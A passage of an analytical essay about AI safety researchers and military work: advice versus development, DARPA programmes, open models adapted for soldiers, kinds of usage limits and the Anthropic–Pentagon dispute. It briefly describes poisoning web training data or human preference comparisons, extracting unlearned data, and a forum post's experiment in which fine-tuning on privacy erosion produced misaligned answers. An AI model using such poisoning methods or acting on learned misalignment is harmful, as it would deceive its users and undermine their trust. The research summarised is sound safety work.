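| Reviewing a design | A verdict or a diagnosis | After a verdict, finding the fault; after a diagnosis, very little |
| Solving a design problem | The remedy | Installing it |

A researcher's advice becomes weapons development when it becomes a requirement in a contract. An admiral who hears a warning about an armed boat can still cancel the boat, delay it or ignore the warning. Once the requirement is in the contract, the contractor has to build a boat that meets it, and the researcher has decided part of how a weapon behaves.

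A researcher who keeps to the advice limit could comment on the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons but not on the specification for the patrol boat. A requirement for one boat helps the navy get that boat, while a general rule, such as one that no naval gun may fire without a person's approval, also applies to boats that nobody has designed yet. Lawyers and legislators often write general rules for weapons, and nobody calls them weapons developers.

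The drawback is that the requirement would probably protect fishing crews better than the warning. The warning may also lead the admiral to order better cameras, and he may well ask her how to fix the software before the meeting is over. Advice can do harm even when the adviser builds nothing, as the psychologists who advised on interrogations showed.

### Executives in uniform

In June 2025 the US Army swore in four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer. None of them was a safety researcher, but the job would have suited one. The Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) calls the members of the new unit "senior advisors" who will work on "targeted projects".

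The Army recruited its advisers before deciding what they would advise on. When Defense One asked an official which projects they would have, the official replied, "There isn't an answer yet" (*'Innovation Corps' tech execs are in training, but don't have assignments yet*, 2025).

The exclusions also came later. *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) reported that the four executives would not recuse themselves from their companies' business with the Pentagon, and quoted an Army spokesman saying they were "not making acquisition decisions". By June 2026, when three more executives joined, the Army described much tighter rules. In DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026), a spokesman said that officers must recuse themselves from any matter that affects their financial interests, that the law bars them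 from selecting vendors, and that lawyers review each task.

These exclusions all concern money, so they would not stop an officer with no financial stake in the patrol boat from writing its requirements or correcting its software. Some of the first group's work seems to have gone beyond warnings. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, told DefenseScoop that they had helped to identify critical munitions supply chains and to transfer self-driving technology from cars to aerial and maritime robots. The Army has published few details, so it is unclear whether they only told officials which methods would transfer or also worked on the engineering. Sam Pullara, who joined in 2026, said the Army needed leaders who could "evaluate a technical architecture in the morning and advise a general in the afternoon". Evaluating an architecture is design review, which the Army evidently also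 counts as advice.

Recusal could prevent a safety researcher from giving her most useful advice. Miller said that Sankar, whose company sells AI to the Army, could not deal with AI programmes as an officer and had helped with talent management instead. A researcher with shares in an AI company would presumably be similarly barred from discussing that company's models, whose weaknesses she knows best.

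The legal review is worth copying, though. If the Army agreed to have its lawyers also check the work against a researcher's own limit, someone besides her would look for breaches before it began, which doesn't happen when an adviser only promises herself not to do design work.

*Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow* (Stan, 2026) reports that a commission requires as little as 112 hours of service a year, and that officers can work remotely. But officers can't refuse a lawful order the way a civilian consultant can refuse a contract, and Miller described these officers as "deployable assets". More researchers may soon have to consider such an offer, because the Navy also wants to commission technology experts directly into its reserve, according to *Navy's new innovation unit seen as key pipeline for bringing private sector* (Harper, 2026).

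### Advice on arms control

A researcher can also advise on how to limit weapons. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at the US Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, think AI researchers should take a leading role in arms control research. They argue that existing methods are inadequate for AI, and that diplomats need researchers to define the dangerous properties of a military system and find ways to measure them. They don't write on the laboratory's behalf.

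Much of what Fujimoto and Benz propose is about verification. Two rival states would have to agree which parts of a system, such as its code, training data, logs and weights (the numbers a model learns in training), they can show inspectors without giving away other secrets. Inspectors might also monitor how much computing power each side uses for military AI. Fujimoto and Benz suspect that computing power is a better guide to danger in military systems than in AI generally, and they want experiments to test this. Their hypothesis is plausible for large models that help plan campaigns but looks doubtful for drones that need only a cheap onboard computer.

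They also want research on how adversaries can cooperate, for example through simulated negotiations among several parties. They want research too on what they call gradual disempowerment, in which commanders hand over decisions bit by bit until people no longer have real control. Researchers would look for the point past which human influence is critically weak, and for ways to notice the loss of control earlier.

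Verification work is further from weapons than most advice is. A tool that finds a hidden capability in a rival's model could still help the researcher's own side find gaps in its own models, and intelligence officers would like to know how much computing power the rival has. But verification works only if both sides trust the tool, which usually means that both have it. A researcher who works only on tools she could give to the other side is following a rule that is easy to check and that excludes the patrol boat.

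The greater doubt is whether the work will have any effect. Fujimoto and Benz concede that their main premise, that arms control reduces catastrophic risk, may be wrong. They mention critics who think that agreements expose a country's weaknesses or make war more likely by disturbing the balance of power. Biological weapons are a discouraging precedent, because states have negotiated for decades without agreeing on a formal way to verify the treaty that bans them. Biology laboratories are numerous, many are private, and most of their techniques have peaceful uses. The same is true of software development, and software is easier to copy and hide. Fujimoto and Benz accept that it may be too soon for AI arms control and suggest that states could begin by sharing information without promising any reductions. A researcher who worked only on this might keep to her limit but have little effect on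 any weapon for some years.

### What the budget categories mean

A researcher can also keep away from weapons development by doing basic research, before anyone has a product in mind. The Pentagon sorts its research spending into numbered categories, and the lowest, 6.1, covers basic research. The definitions in this table come from the National Academies' *U.S. Army Futures Command Research Program Realignment* (2022), and the examples are invented.

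| Category | Definition, in brief | What it might pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1, basic research | Study of the fundamental aspects of phenomena, without specific products or processes in mind | Finding out why neural networks are overconfident |
| 6.2, applied research | Study of how to meet a recognised and specific need | Finding which corrections still work on images taken at sea |
| 6.3, advanced technology development | Building components and prototypes for field experiments or simulated tests | Fitting the corrected software to a trial patrol boat |

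Categories 6.4 to 6.7 mostly cover later work, such as developing a particular system for production and upgrading it afterwards.

The Pentagon's definition of basic research (budget category 6.1) includes the new military capabilities it hopes the research may lead to, in areas such as "detection, tracking, surveillance" and guidance. Detection and tracking are both steps in the kill chain.

Congress ordered a study of whether the Pentagon was spending 6.1 (basic research) money on applied work. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Department of Defense Basic Research* (2005) found that it wasn't doing so to any significant extent. But the council also concluded that having specific applications in mind was not "a useful criterion" for telling basic from applied research. That seems right, since two people can run the same experiment on overconfidence, one out of curiosity and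 the other for use on patrol boats. The council proposed defining basic research by its "potential for broad, rather than specific, application". The definitions the National Academies printed in 2022 still had the old wording.

The council also rejected the idea that research moves in sequence from 6.1 to 6.2 to 6.3. It thought all three happen at once and inform each other. For example, engineers testing the patrol boat might find that glare off the water misleads the software in a way nobody understands, and take the problem to a university. The professor who solved it could be doing basic research by any reasonable definition while also repairing a weapon.

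A researcher learns very little from a project's funding category about whether the work will be used in a weapon. A prototype robot for carrying stretchers would count as 6.3, a later stage than basic research (6.1). ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards* lists a Navy-backed study of ultra-high-temperature materials in hypersonic flow among the basic-research awards that the Pentagon announced for 2026, and the Navy might use such materials in hypersonic weapons. The category does give the researcher some information about timing, because a 6.1 result usually needs a lot more work before anyone can use it.

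### AICRAFT and its critics

Alignment researchers argued over the 6.1 label in early 2026 because of a project called AICRAFT (Artificial Intelligence Control Research Amplification & Framework for Talent). DARPA funded it as a "seedling", a small exploratory project, and the company AE Studio ran it. AE Studio hypothesized that alignment researchers have more ideas than they have engineers to test them. It planned to choose six researchers and give each a professional engineering team for two weeks.

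Each researcher would spend about four hours on planning and demonstrations, for a stipend of $1,000. The engineers would work more than 60 hours, and AE Studio would provide cloud computing and access to frontier models. Applicants had until 27 March to submit a 500-word abstract on a testable idea in alignment, control or interpretability. AE Studio especially wanted risky ideas that an employer or an ordinary grant wouldn't support. Each researcher would get a final report, and AE Studio would recommend the most promising pilots to DARPA for another three months.

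Judging by those hours, a part-time adviser could still be developing a lot. At AICRAFT's ratio, a reserve officer who served only the Army's minimum of 112 hours could direct nearly 1,700 hours of engineering.

AE Studio advertised AICRAFT on an online forum that many alignment researchers read. A strongly anti-war reader objected that the advertisement didn't belong there, and compared AE Studio to an oil company recruiting for greener drilling at an environmental conference. The reader's deeper complaint was that alignment makes a model reliably do what its operator wants, and a military would use that reliability to build AI that was as dangerous as possible. The reader wanted AI to have firm moral principles of its own, including respect for peace and the law.

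A defender of the project argued that AICRAFT was 6.1 research, meaning fundamental science of the kind the National Science Foundation funds. By this reasoning, anyone who thinks AICRAFT shouldn't happen must also think all basic research on alignment should stop. The defender added that asking for AI with good values was a wish, not a technical proposal, and that refusing the work would only leave the military with worse systems. This last argument is about the effect of refusing, not about whether AICRAFT is basic research.

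The defender is right that if one of the six pilots found a better way to make models admit uncertainty, a hospital could use it as easily as a navy, whoever had paid for it. But the reader objected to the customer and its purposes, and the budget category doesn't answer that objection. Someone can support alignment research and still not want a military agency to decide which ideas get another three months. AE Studio also advertised the military purpose. It told applicants that armed forces need reliable systems and that this need could drive alignment research, and it hoped that successful pilots would attract far more government money. Those hopes are reasonable, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody has an application in mind.

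Military alignment research can also make AI less dangerous, so the reader's argument goes too far in treating it only as a way to build more dangerous AI. A patrol boat that asks for help when it is unsure is less dangerous to fishing crews than one that doesn't. But the navy may be willing to buy only that version, so the research could make each boat safer while increasing the number of boats.

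### AI Forge

The researchers in AICRAFT brought their own questions, whereas the government and the AI industry supply the questions in AI Forge, the larger programme that DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation. DARPA drew up its first list of 15 challenges after a workshop in January 2026 with eight AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA introduces the list by noting that AI systems are entering "warfighting functions".

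| | AICRAFT | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | The researcher | DARPA, after consulting companies and agencies |
| Who chooses the projects | AE Studio | A governing council |
| Length | Two weeks, perhaps three months more | 12 months |
| Money | $1,000 for each researcher, plus the engineers | Up to $1.5m a project in the first round |
| What comes out | A final report | A demonstration to the council and openly licensed work |

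Many of the 15 challenges would suit any civilian laboratory, such as tracing the cause of a failure that appears only after a long series of steps, or testing agents that can tell when they are being tested. Others have conditions that reflect the military customer, such as correcting an agent while it runs "without degrading mission performance" and stopping it from carrying secrets between classification levels.

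DARPA's challenge on continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data after deployment, is to prevent an enemy from feeding such a model false data. DARPA starts from the position that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks", so a researcher who suspects that military systems shouldn't learn in the field at all would have to begin by accepting the opposite. None of the 15 challenges is about verifying an arms control agreement, and the rules exclude national laboratories, so Fujimoto and Benz's employer couldn't apply.

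The second round is closer still to particular uses. It adds a fourth subject, AI assurance, and one of its questions is how to justify continued trust in a system "for a particular mission as conditions change", as GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* puts it. (GovSignals runs the programme's online platform.)

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) asks universities for "fundamental AI research aimed at solving" its national-security challenges. The government sees no contradiction in this because NSDD-189, a 1985 presidential directive, defines fundamental research as basic or applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. The definition depends on openness, so a project can meet it while aiming directly at a military problem.

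### What open publication changes

AI Forge expects its teams to release their work under a permissive licence, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code. AI Forge lists the Army, Navy, Air Force, Cyber Command and Special Operations Command among its sponsors. They can all use the results, as can car companies and rival armies.

Open publication therefore can't keep a result out of weapons, because any weapons maker can read the paper. If a method for correcting overconfidence is public, a contractor can put it in the patrol boat whether DARPA or a cancer charity funded the research, so refusing the military's money gives a researcher hardly any control over where her method is used.

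Publishing research spreads its benefits more widely than keeping it secret, but not evenly. Sponsors see the demonstrations and have the data and engineers to apply a method quickly. Publishing work on adversarial robustness also helps both attackers and defenders, as publishing software flaws does.

Openness is useful to a researcher mainly because she can check it. She will probably never learn whether her method is running on a patrol boat, but she will know if someone stops her from publishing it. The National Research Council listed the freedom to publish without permission and the absence of restrictions on researchers' nationality among the characteristics of basic research. AI Forge doesn't meet the nationality criterion, because only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project, and every foreign participant, including permanent residents, needs approval. In January 2026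 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, ordered stronger protections against foreign exploitation of research the Pentagon funds, according to ExecutiveGov. Such protections needn't restrict publication, but a researcher who relies on openness should reread the terms whenever they change.

Military funding mostly influences which questions researchers study and which answers they can give. Before signing, a team that wants to work on continual learning could ask the governing council whether it may spend the year testing DARPA's assumption and publish the result if the risks outweigh the benefits. The team could judge the work better from the council's answer than from the work's budget category.

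## What does a limit on use restrict when the model is general-purpose?

A researcher offered a military grant can ask what the money is for and refuse it if a limit rules out that use. The same limit gives her almost nothing to refuse when she improves a general-purpose model, because the improvement isn't tied to one use. If she makes the model better at following instructions, it follows them better for a pharmacist, a novelist and an officer who ranks targets. The limit starts to restrict work only when someone, usually not the same researcher, adapts the model to a particular job or connects it to particular data.

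Small improvements in a model's reliability can matter a great deal to every user. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets each step of a task right 90% of the time. It will finish a 20-step task without a mistake about 12% of the time. If a researcher raises the rate for each step to 98%, the model will finish without a mistake about 67% of the time. The calculation is the same whether the model is putting together a patient's medical history or a file on a suspected missile launcher.

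### One technique, from a safety paper to a war

Language models first learn to predict text, which doesn't teach them to do what people ask. A model that has read a lot of exam papers may answer a question with another question. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI researchers treated this as an alignment problem and trained models to act on the user's intention. They had people compare answers to the same request, trained a second model to predict which answers people preferred, and then trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model scored highly.

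The scoring uses the same formula as the patrol boat's software. If answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−(a − b))), so an answer that scores 2 points more should win about 88% of comparisons. The formula does not depend on the subject. When a person prefers the summary that keeps to three sentences, the model learns to keep to three sentences on any subject. The resulting model, InstructGPT, followed explicit constraints more reliably than GPT-3.

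OpenAI built ChatGPT with closely related methods, and other companies adopted their own versions. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model that anyone can download, change and run. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company EdgeRunner AI then adapted it for soldiers. The company used language models to turn military documents into 1.6 million questions and answers, and fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on them. The adapted model runs without a network connection, because in a war the data centre or the link to it may be gone.

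EdgeRunner's engineers wanted to add military knowledge without damaging what the model could already do. They compared the retrained model with the original on six public tests at three settings each, including a test of whether a model obeys simple instructions, such as using a keyword a certain number of times. Only one of the 18 comparisons showed a statistically significant loss, which is about what chance would produce. The free model they downloaded could already follow instructions, an ability the 2022 paper had pursued for the sake of alignment, and it kept that ability after the military training.

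EdgeRunner also reports that its small model matches or beats GPT-5, then OpenAI's flagship, on most of its military tests. That claim is weaker than it sounds, because the model won three of 12 comparisons, lost two and tied seven, and a tie means only that the test couldn't show a difference. One result counted as a tie was on 142 questions about cyber operations, at the medium setting, where the model's error rate was 39% higher than GPT-5's. EdgeRunner keeps the questions secret for national security reasons, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. It ran them all with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's program for evaluating models, so a second piece of safety work reached the military without anyone asking its makers.

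Claude has been used further along the kill chain, if press reports are right. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) cites a Washington Post report, based on unnamed sources, about Palantir's Maven Smart System with Claude built in. The system reportedly proposed hundreds of targets before the strikes on Iran, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, then analysed the results afterwards. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites the Guardian's reporting that Palantir's system also recommends weapons and assesses the legal grounds for a strike.

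The sources describe what the whole system did but don't specify Claude's part in it. Even Anthropic may be unable to find out. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei said in June 2026 that he didn't know what role Claude had played in a strike that killed 120 children at an Iranian school. A researcher who once worked on Claude's ability to follow instructions knows even less about its role than he does.

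None of the four limits between total refusal and "all lawful purposes" restricts the 2022 research, which involved no target, enemy or weapon. The company that sells a model can write limits into its terms, but it can't see how the model is used when it runs offline on a soldier's laptop. The limits first apply directly when somebody adapts the model for a military.

| Limit | What it would restrict when EdgeRunner or Palantir adapts a model |
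|---|---|
| Assurance but not targeting | Training on how to choose targets, and any connection to target lists |
| Defence but not offence | Training on infantry attacks, but not on treating the wounded |
| Nothing in nuclear command and control | Training on warning or launch procedures, and installation in a warning centre |
| Advice but not development | All of the adaptation, though not telling the army what the model gets wrong |

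The people who can keep these limits therefore work at EdgeRunner or Palantir. Researchers who work on the underlying model have some influence, because they can choose between a small model that fits on a laptop and a large one that stays in a data centre. But civilian users such as rural clinics also want the small model, so declining to work on it would affect them too.

### Object, capability, purpose or user

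A limit can be defined by a weapon, a skill, a purpose or an institution. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon involved mass domestic surveillance, which is a purpose, and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* says the company's contracts had never included either.

Limits on objects are the easiest to check, and export controls already work this way for some software. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Double edged tech*, both the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among about 40 countries, and the EU's rules cover software made specifically for developing weapons but leave out software that is "generally available to the public". A torpedo's guidance program is covered, but a model that anyone can download presumably isn't, even if an army uses it to rank targets.

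A limit on a capability applies to any product that has it, whatever the product is called. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) describes a drug-discovery model that suggested 40,000 possible biochemical weapons in six hours after its makers reversed a setting that normally steered it away from toxic molecules. A rule against designing toxic molecules would prohibit that experiment, but a rule against predicting toxicity would also stop chemists from screening out dangerous drugs. The skills that help with targeting are even more ordinary and include reading, summarising and recognising vehicles. Makers can train a model to refuse certain tasks, but people with its weights can remove the refusals.

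A limit on purpose can allow a skill in one case and forbid it in another. Anthropic supports using its models for lawful foreign intelligence, so Claude may link one set of phone records and not another. But whoever enforces the limit has to know whose records they are and why somebody wants them linked, and may not be able to tell either from a request to match 500 phone numbers.

To enforce a limit on users, a company only needs to know who the customer is, but the limit misses customers who don't identify themselves. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reported in September 2026 that an adversary linked to Iran had used Claude to try to target American naval forces, as Anthropic had disclosed. A company that refused all contracts with armies could still have had that user, and it would also have refused army medics.

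The table applies one invented limit of each sort to five invented requests.

| Request | No autonomous weapons (object) | No finding ships in pictures (capability) | No help in choosing what to attack (purpose) | No armed forces (user) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A navy wants a patrol boat to fire on its own at ships it recognises | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A headquarters wants a model to rank targets from written reports | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
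| Someone with an ordinary account uploads satellite pictures and asks where a fleet is, so that he can attack it | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden, if anyone notices | Allowed, unless someone identifies him |
| An army wants a model to answer medics' questions | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A civilian coastguard is looking for a missing fishing boat | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

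Only the limit on purpose gives, in every row, the answer that most people who object to targeting would want. It is also the hardest to enforce, as the example of the man with the satellite pictures shows. Arms control faces the same choice with any technology that has civilian uses. *Die Herausforderungen der Regulierung von Dual-Use-Technologien in der Rüstungskontrolle*, from the Bavarian research institute bidt, argues that banning such a technology outright is generally neither possible nor desirable, so negotiators have to define its legitimate uses.

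### The general-purpose criterion

The chemical and biological weapons treaties define legitimate uses through the general-purpose criterion, which bans purposes rather than particular substances. According to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the Chemical Weapons Convention counts every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. Armies may also use toxic chemicals for purposes that don't depend on their toxicity, such as fuel.

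A waterworks may therefore store tonnes of chlorine, but an artillery shell filled with it is a banned weapon. The criterion also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet. The treaty's lists of chemicals determine what inspectors check, not what is illegal. As the European Leadership Network points out, the criterion applies whether or not AI is involved, so a nerve agent designed by a model is as illegal as any other.

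A state could evade such a rule by claiming a peaceful purpose if the treaty didn't also require the type and quantity of a chemical to fit that purpose. A laboratory might need a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks, but no laboratory needs 20 tonnes. The treaty generally treats a plant as a weapons factory if it makes a chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year. As an example of the limit on type, the U.S. government says that the police can't use nerve gas to catch escaped prisoners.

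Enforcement also depends on states declaring their stocks and plants and letting inspectors in. By 2023, member states had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, although Syria used chemical weapons after joining. The Biological Weapons Convention has almost the same criterion but no formal verification, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), and the Soviet Union ran a very large secret weapons programme after signing it. Quantity is also weaker evidence in biology, because a small sample of bacteria can grow into a large one.

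AI is more like the bacteria, because one file serves every user and costs almost nothing to copy, so no amount of a model is clearly too large for peaceful use. Computing power is the closest thing to a quantity, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes the chemical treaty as a precedent for controlling it, since the ingredients and factories for chemical weapons also have civilian uses. But computing power mostly indicates how large a model is, not what it is for, and EdgeRunner's model is a small fraction of the size of the leading ones. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that rules for AI should instead be based on intended use and foreseeable effects, as the laws of war are for weapons.

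Governments would also need to agree on what to ban. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have promised never to use chemical weapons, even in retaliation. No comparable agreement covers software that helps choose targets, which is lawful and in demand among armies. The closest is a promise by some nuclear states that people will decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

The Hoover Institution draws a sharper contrast, arguing that chemical agents "could be clearly identified and banned" whereas AI is a collection of dual-use technologies. The claim about chemical agents is true of nerve gas but not of chlorine, and the treaty's drafters wrote the criterion to deal with both. The main thing AI lacks is physical evidence of purpose, such as the quantity of a chemical or the factory that makes it.

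Once somebody adapts a model, there is some evidence of its type. A data set of 1.6 million military records is good evidence of what a model is for, and a connection to a gun's fire-control system is nearly conclusive. A researcher could apply this half of the criterion by comparing what a customer asks her to build with the customer's stated purpose. If a contractor describes a project as logistics but supplies strike assessments as training data, the type doesn't fit the purpose, and she can refuse or ask why. She can do this without inspectors by looking at the data, the required outputs and the list of people who will read them. The check doesn't help a researcher who improves the original model.

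### Separate models for soldiers and civilians

If armies had their own models, improving a commercial model would no longer automatically improve theirs. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) suggest that this separation may be necessary, though their reasons concern security and civilians, not researchers' consciences. They argue that policymakers have worried too much about models helping to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and too little about models that already support surveillance and targeting.

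They argue that a person who posted photographs for friends may have contributed to a system that an army, perhaps an enemy one, uses to find people like him. Companies train general-purpose models on huge amounts of personal information, some scraped from the web and some bought from brokers. Facts about where someone lives, whom he knows and what he does are useful to both advertisers and intelligence officers. A model trained on those facts may output them or inferences from them, and no reliable method removes them afterwards. In some experiments with "unlearning", which tries to remove a particular item from a model, attackers reconstructed the item by comparing the model before and after.

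They also argue that commercial models come with flaws. An attacker can plant false material on web pages that companies are likely to collect for training. The technique in the 2022 paper can also be attacked, because a hostile worker paid to compare answers could consistently prefer bad ones. Fine-tuning for military use may not remove such flaws. Military engineers normally insist on traceability, a record of where every part of a system came from, and nobody can provide one for a model trained on much of the web. EdgeRunner can account for its own 1.6 million records, but not for the data that OpenAI used earlier.

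The argument about flaws is the stronger of the two, because it requires only one compromised source and a military that can't check. The argument about personal data has thinner evidence. Its main examples of civilian deaths involve three Israeli systems, Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy, and Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that none of these is a general-purpose model. The press accounts of Maven mention classified satellite and surveillance data, not anything from Claude's web training data. Personal data probably matters more to an army without satellites, which may have little except a commercial model and what people have posted online.

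Khlaaf and colleagues admit that a separate military model would not solve everything. It would still make mistakes, and an enemy who could observe its outputs might still extract its data. It would also use published techniques, including the one from 2022. But separation would give a researcher's claim "I don't work on the military model" a definite meaning, which it lacks while there is only one model.

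### Rules for the system in use

Regulators can avoid the problem of the general-purpose model by waiting until somebody puts it to use. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose this in their 2025 paper, with a definition based on how a system behaves and not on labels such as "fully autonomous". A system would need extra oversight if it met both of two conditions:

- It depends on machine learning to function, in a way that brings the risks typical of AI, such as misidentifying targets, escalating unpredictably or getting worse in unfamiliar places.
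- At least one of its AI capabilities contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force, with some autonomy, whether or not a person oversees it.

The Harpy fails the first condition because it homes in on radar by simple rules, and a model that answers medics' questions fails the second. The armed patrol boat meets both. If the reports are right, Maven with Claude in it does too, even though officers approve the strikes. The definition's main advantage over "autonomous weapon" is that it covers Maven, which that term would leave out.

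Meeting both conditions would lead to tests, but usually not to a ban. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want a voluntary group of states to agree on standards for how well a system must work outside the conditions it was trained for, and to revise them as new failures appear. They do want to ban "AI generals", systems that give orders to human soldiers. They also want universities and companies to separate civilian from military staff, models, computers and funding.

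Simmons-Edler and colleagues also make a proposal that concerns the safety of the people who build general-purpose models. Under the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a civilian object can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action. Simmons-Edler and colleagues ask states to settle how this applies to a data centre that serves hospitals and a targeting system at once, and to the people who run it, which nobody has yet done.

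Their second condition concerns the job a system does more than its behaviour, so the proposal amounts to a limit by purpose that applies where the purpose is visible. That makes sense for a regulator who can inspect the finished system, but it offers little to a researcher at the company that trained the model, who may never learn that such a system exists.

In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) sort military uses into decision support, weapons, support for operations, and office work, and show that an objection to one often doesn't apply to another. For example, the worry that officers will trust a target list too readily doesn't apply to a swarm's navigation. They conclude that debates and rules should name particular systems and their purposes. A researcher who promises to avoid "military AI" would do well to do the same, because her promise covers payroll software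 but may not cover a commercial model that ranks targets.

But naming the system isn't enough when one general-purpose model does several of these jobs. Wood and colleagues themselves say that one can rarely tell from a system whether its use is permissible, and that context usually matters more. A more precise promise would name the job, for example "I won't adapt any model to change which people or objects an officer considers attacking".

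### Could military training spoil the model for everyone else?

If one model serves everybody, military work might also change how it behaves for civilians. *Emergent misalignment and the Anthropic dispute*, a 2026 forum post, argues that allowing frontier models to be used for mass domestic surveillance and as fully autonomous weapons creates a significant risk of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. Betley and colleagues demonstrated this effect in 2025 by training GPT-4o to write code with security holes without disclosing them. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

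The post's preferred explanation is that a language model can play many characters, and training teaches it which one it is. If the assistant in the training examples secretly harms its users, the model learns that it is the sort of character who would do that.

The post also reports a small experiment. The researchers fine-tuned copies of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, on three sets of 3,000 questions and answers. Two sets contained examples of undermining people's privacy, mildly in one and severely in the other, and the third contained examples of rash independent action. They then asked each copy open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had GPT-4o score the replies. They counted a reply as misaligned if it was coherent, scored badly and wasn't simply about the subject of the training.

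| Version of the model | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.25% |
| Trained on mild erosion of privacy | 0.25% |
| Trained on severe erosion of privacy | 11.25% |
| Trained on rash independent action | 0% |

The striking result for severe erosion of privacy supports much less than the post's opening claim, because that claim is about letting a military use a model and the experiment is about training one. A model's weights don't change when an officer types a request, so use alone can't cause this effect. It could arise if a company fine-tuned a model for surveillance or trained its next model on records of military use.

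The experiment also provides no support for the part of the claim about weapons. The authors tested rash independent action instead of weapons because they understood Anthropic's objection to be about reliability, and they found no effect. They say training on weapons might give a different result.

Even the surveillance result may not carry over to real military training. In the training examples, an assistant gave its users wrong or harmful advice, such as not to bother with two-factor authentication, whereas an analyst's tool does what the analyst openly asks, however much that harms the people under surveillance. This difference seems to matter, because the broader misalignment didn't appear when Betley and colleagues changed their examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class. The post describes a remedy based on the same principle, inoculation prompting, in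 which the training examples explicitly ask for the bad behaviour. According to the post, the remedy is brittle and doesn't remove the effect entirely.

The claim is therefore a good reason to test models, but not enough by itself to justify refusing all military work. A company that fine-tunes a model for a military can keep it as a separate copy, so that any damage doesn't affect the civilian version. It can also ask that copy open-ended questions unrelated to the fine-tuning before officers rely on it. EdgeRunner's published tests included one on popular misconceptions, where its model did no worse than the original, but they did not include a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world.

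## Can contracts, technical controls and courts hold a limit in place?

Once a military is using a company's model, the company can rely only on what the contract forbids, what it can still see, and what it can do about a breach. These can hold a few limits fairly well, mainly limits on where a model runs and on large-scale surveillance. They are much less likely to hold the limit many safety researchers worry about losing, that a person must decide whom to attack. In 2026 Anthropic insisted on that limit against the Pentagon's wishes and lost its defence contracts. Anthropic sued over how the Pentagon had treated it, so neither court that heard the case had to consider making the Pentagon obey a supplier's limit.

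### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. By January 2026 the Pentagon's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But Anthropic always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

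The Pentagon accepted these exclusions at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200m.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon said Anthropic must drop all its restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its two exclusions. It thought Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. It objected to surveillance mainly because it considered the law out of date. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a model can combine them into a detailed picture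 of anyone's life. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user had intended.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every department contract for AI services. Dario Amodei and Emil Michael had been trading draft wording since December, when they had their disputed exchange about missile defence. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department.

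He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from defence work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a security risk and the second treats its product as essential to defence.

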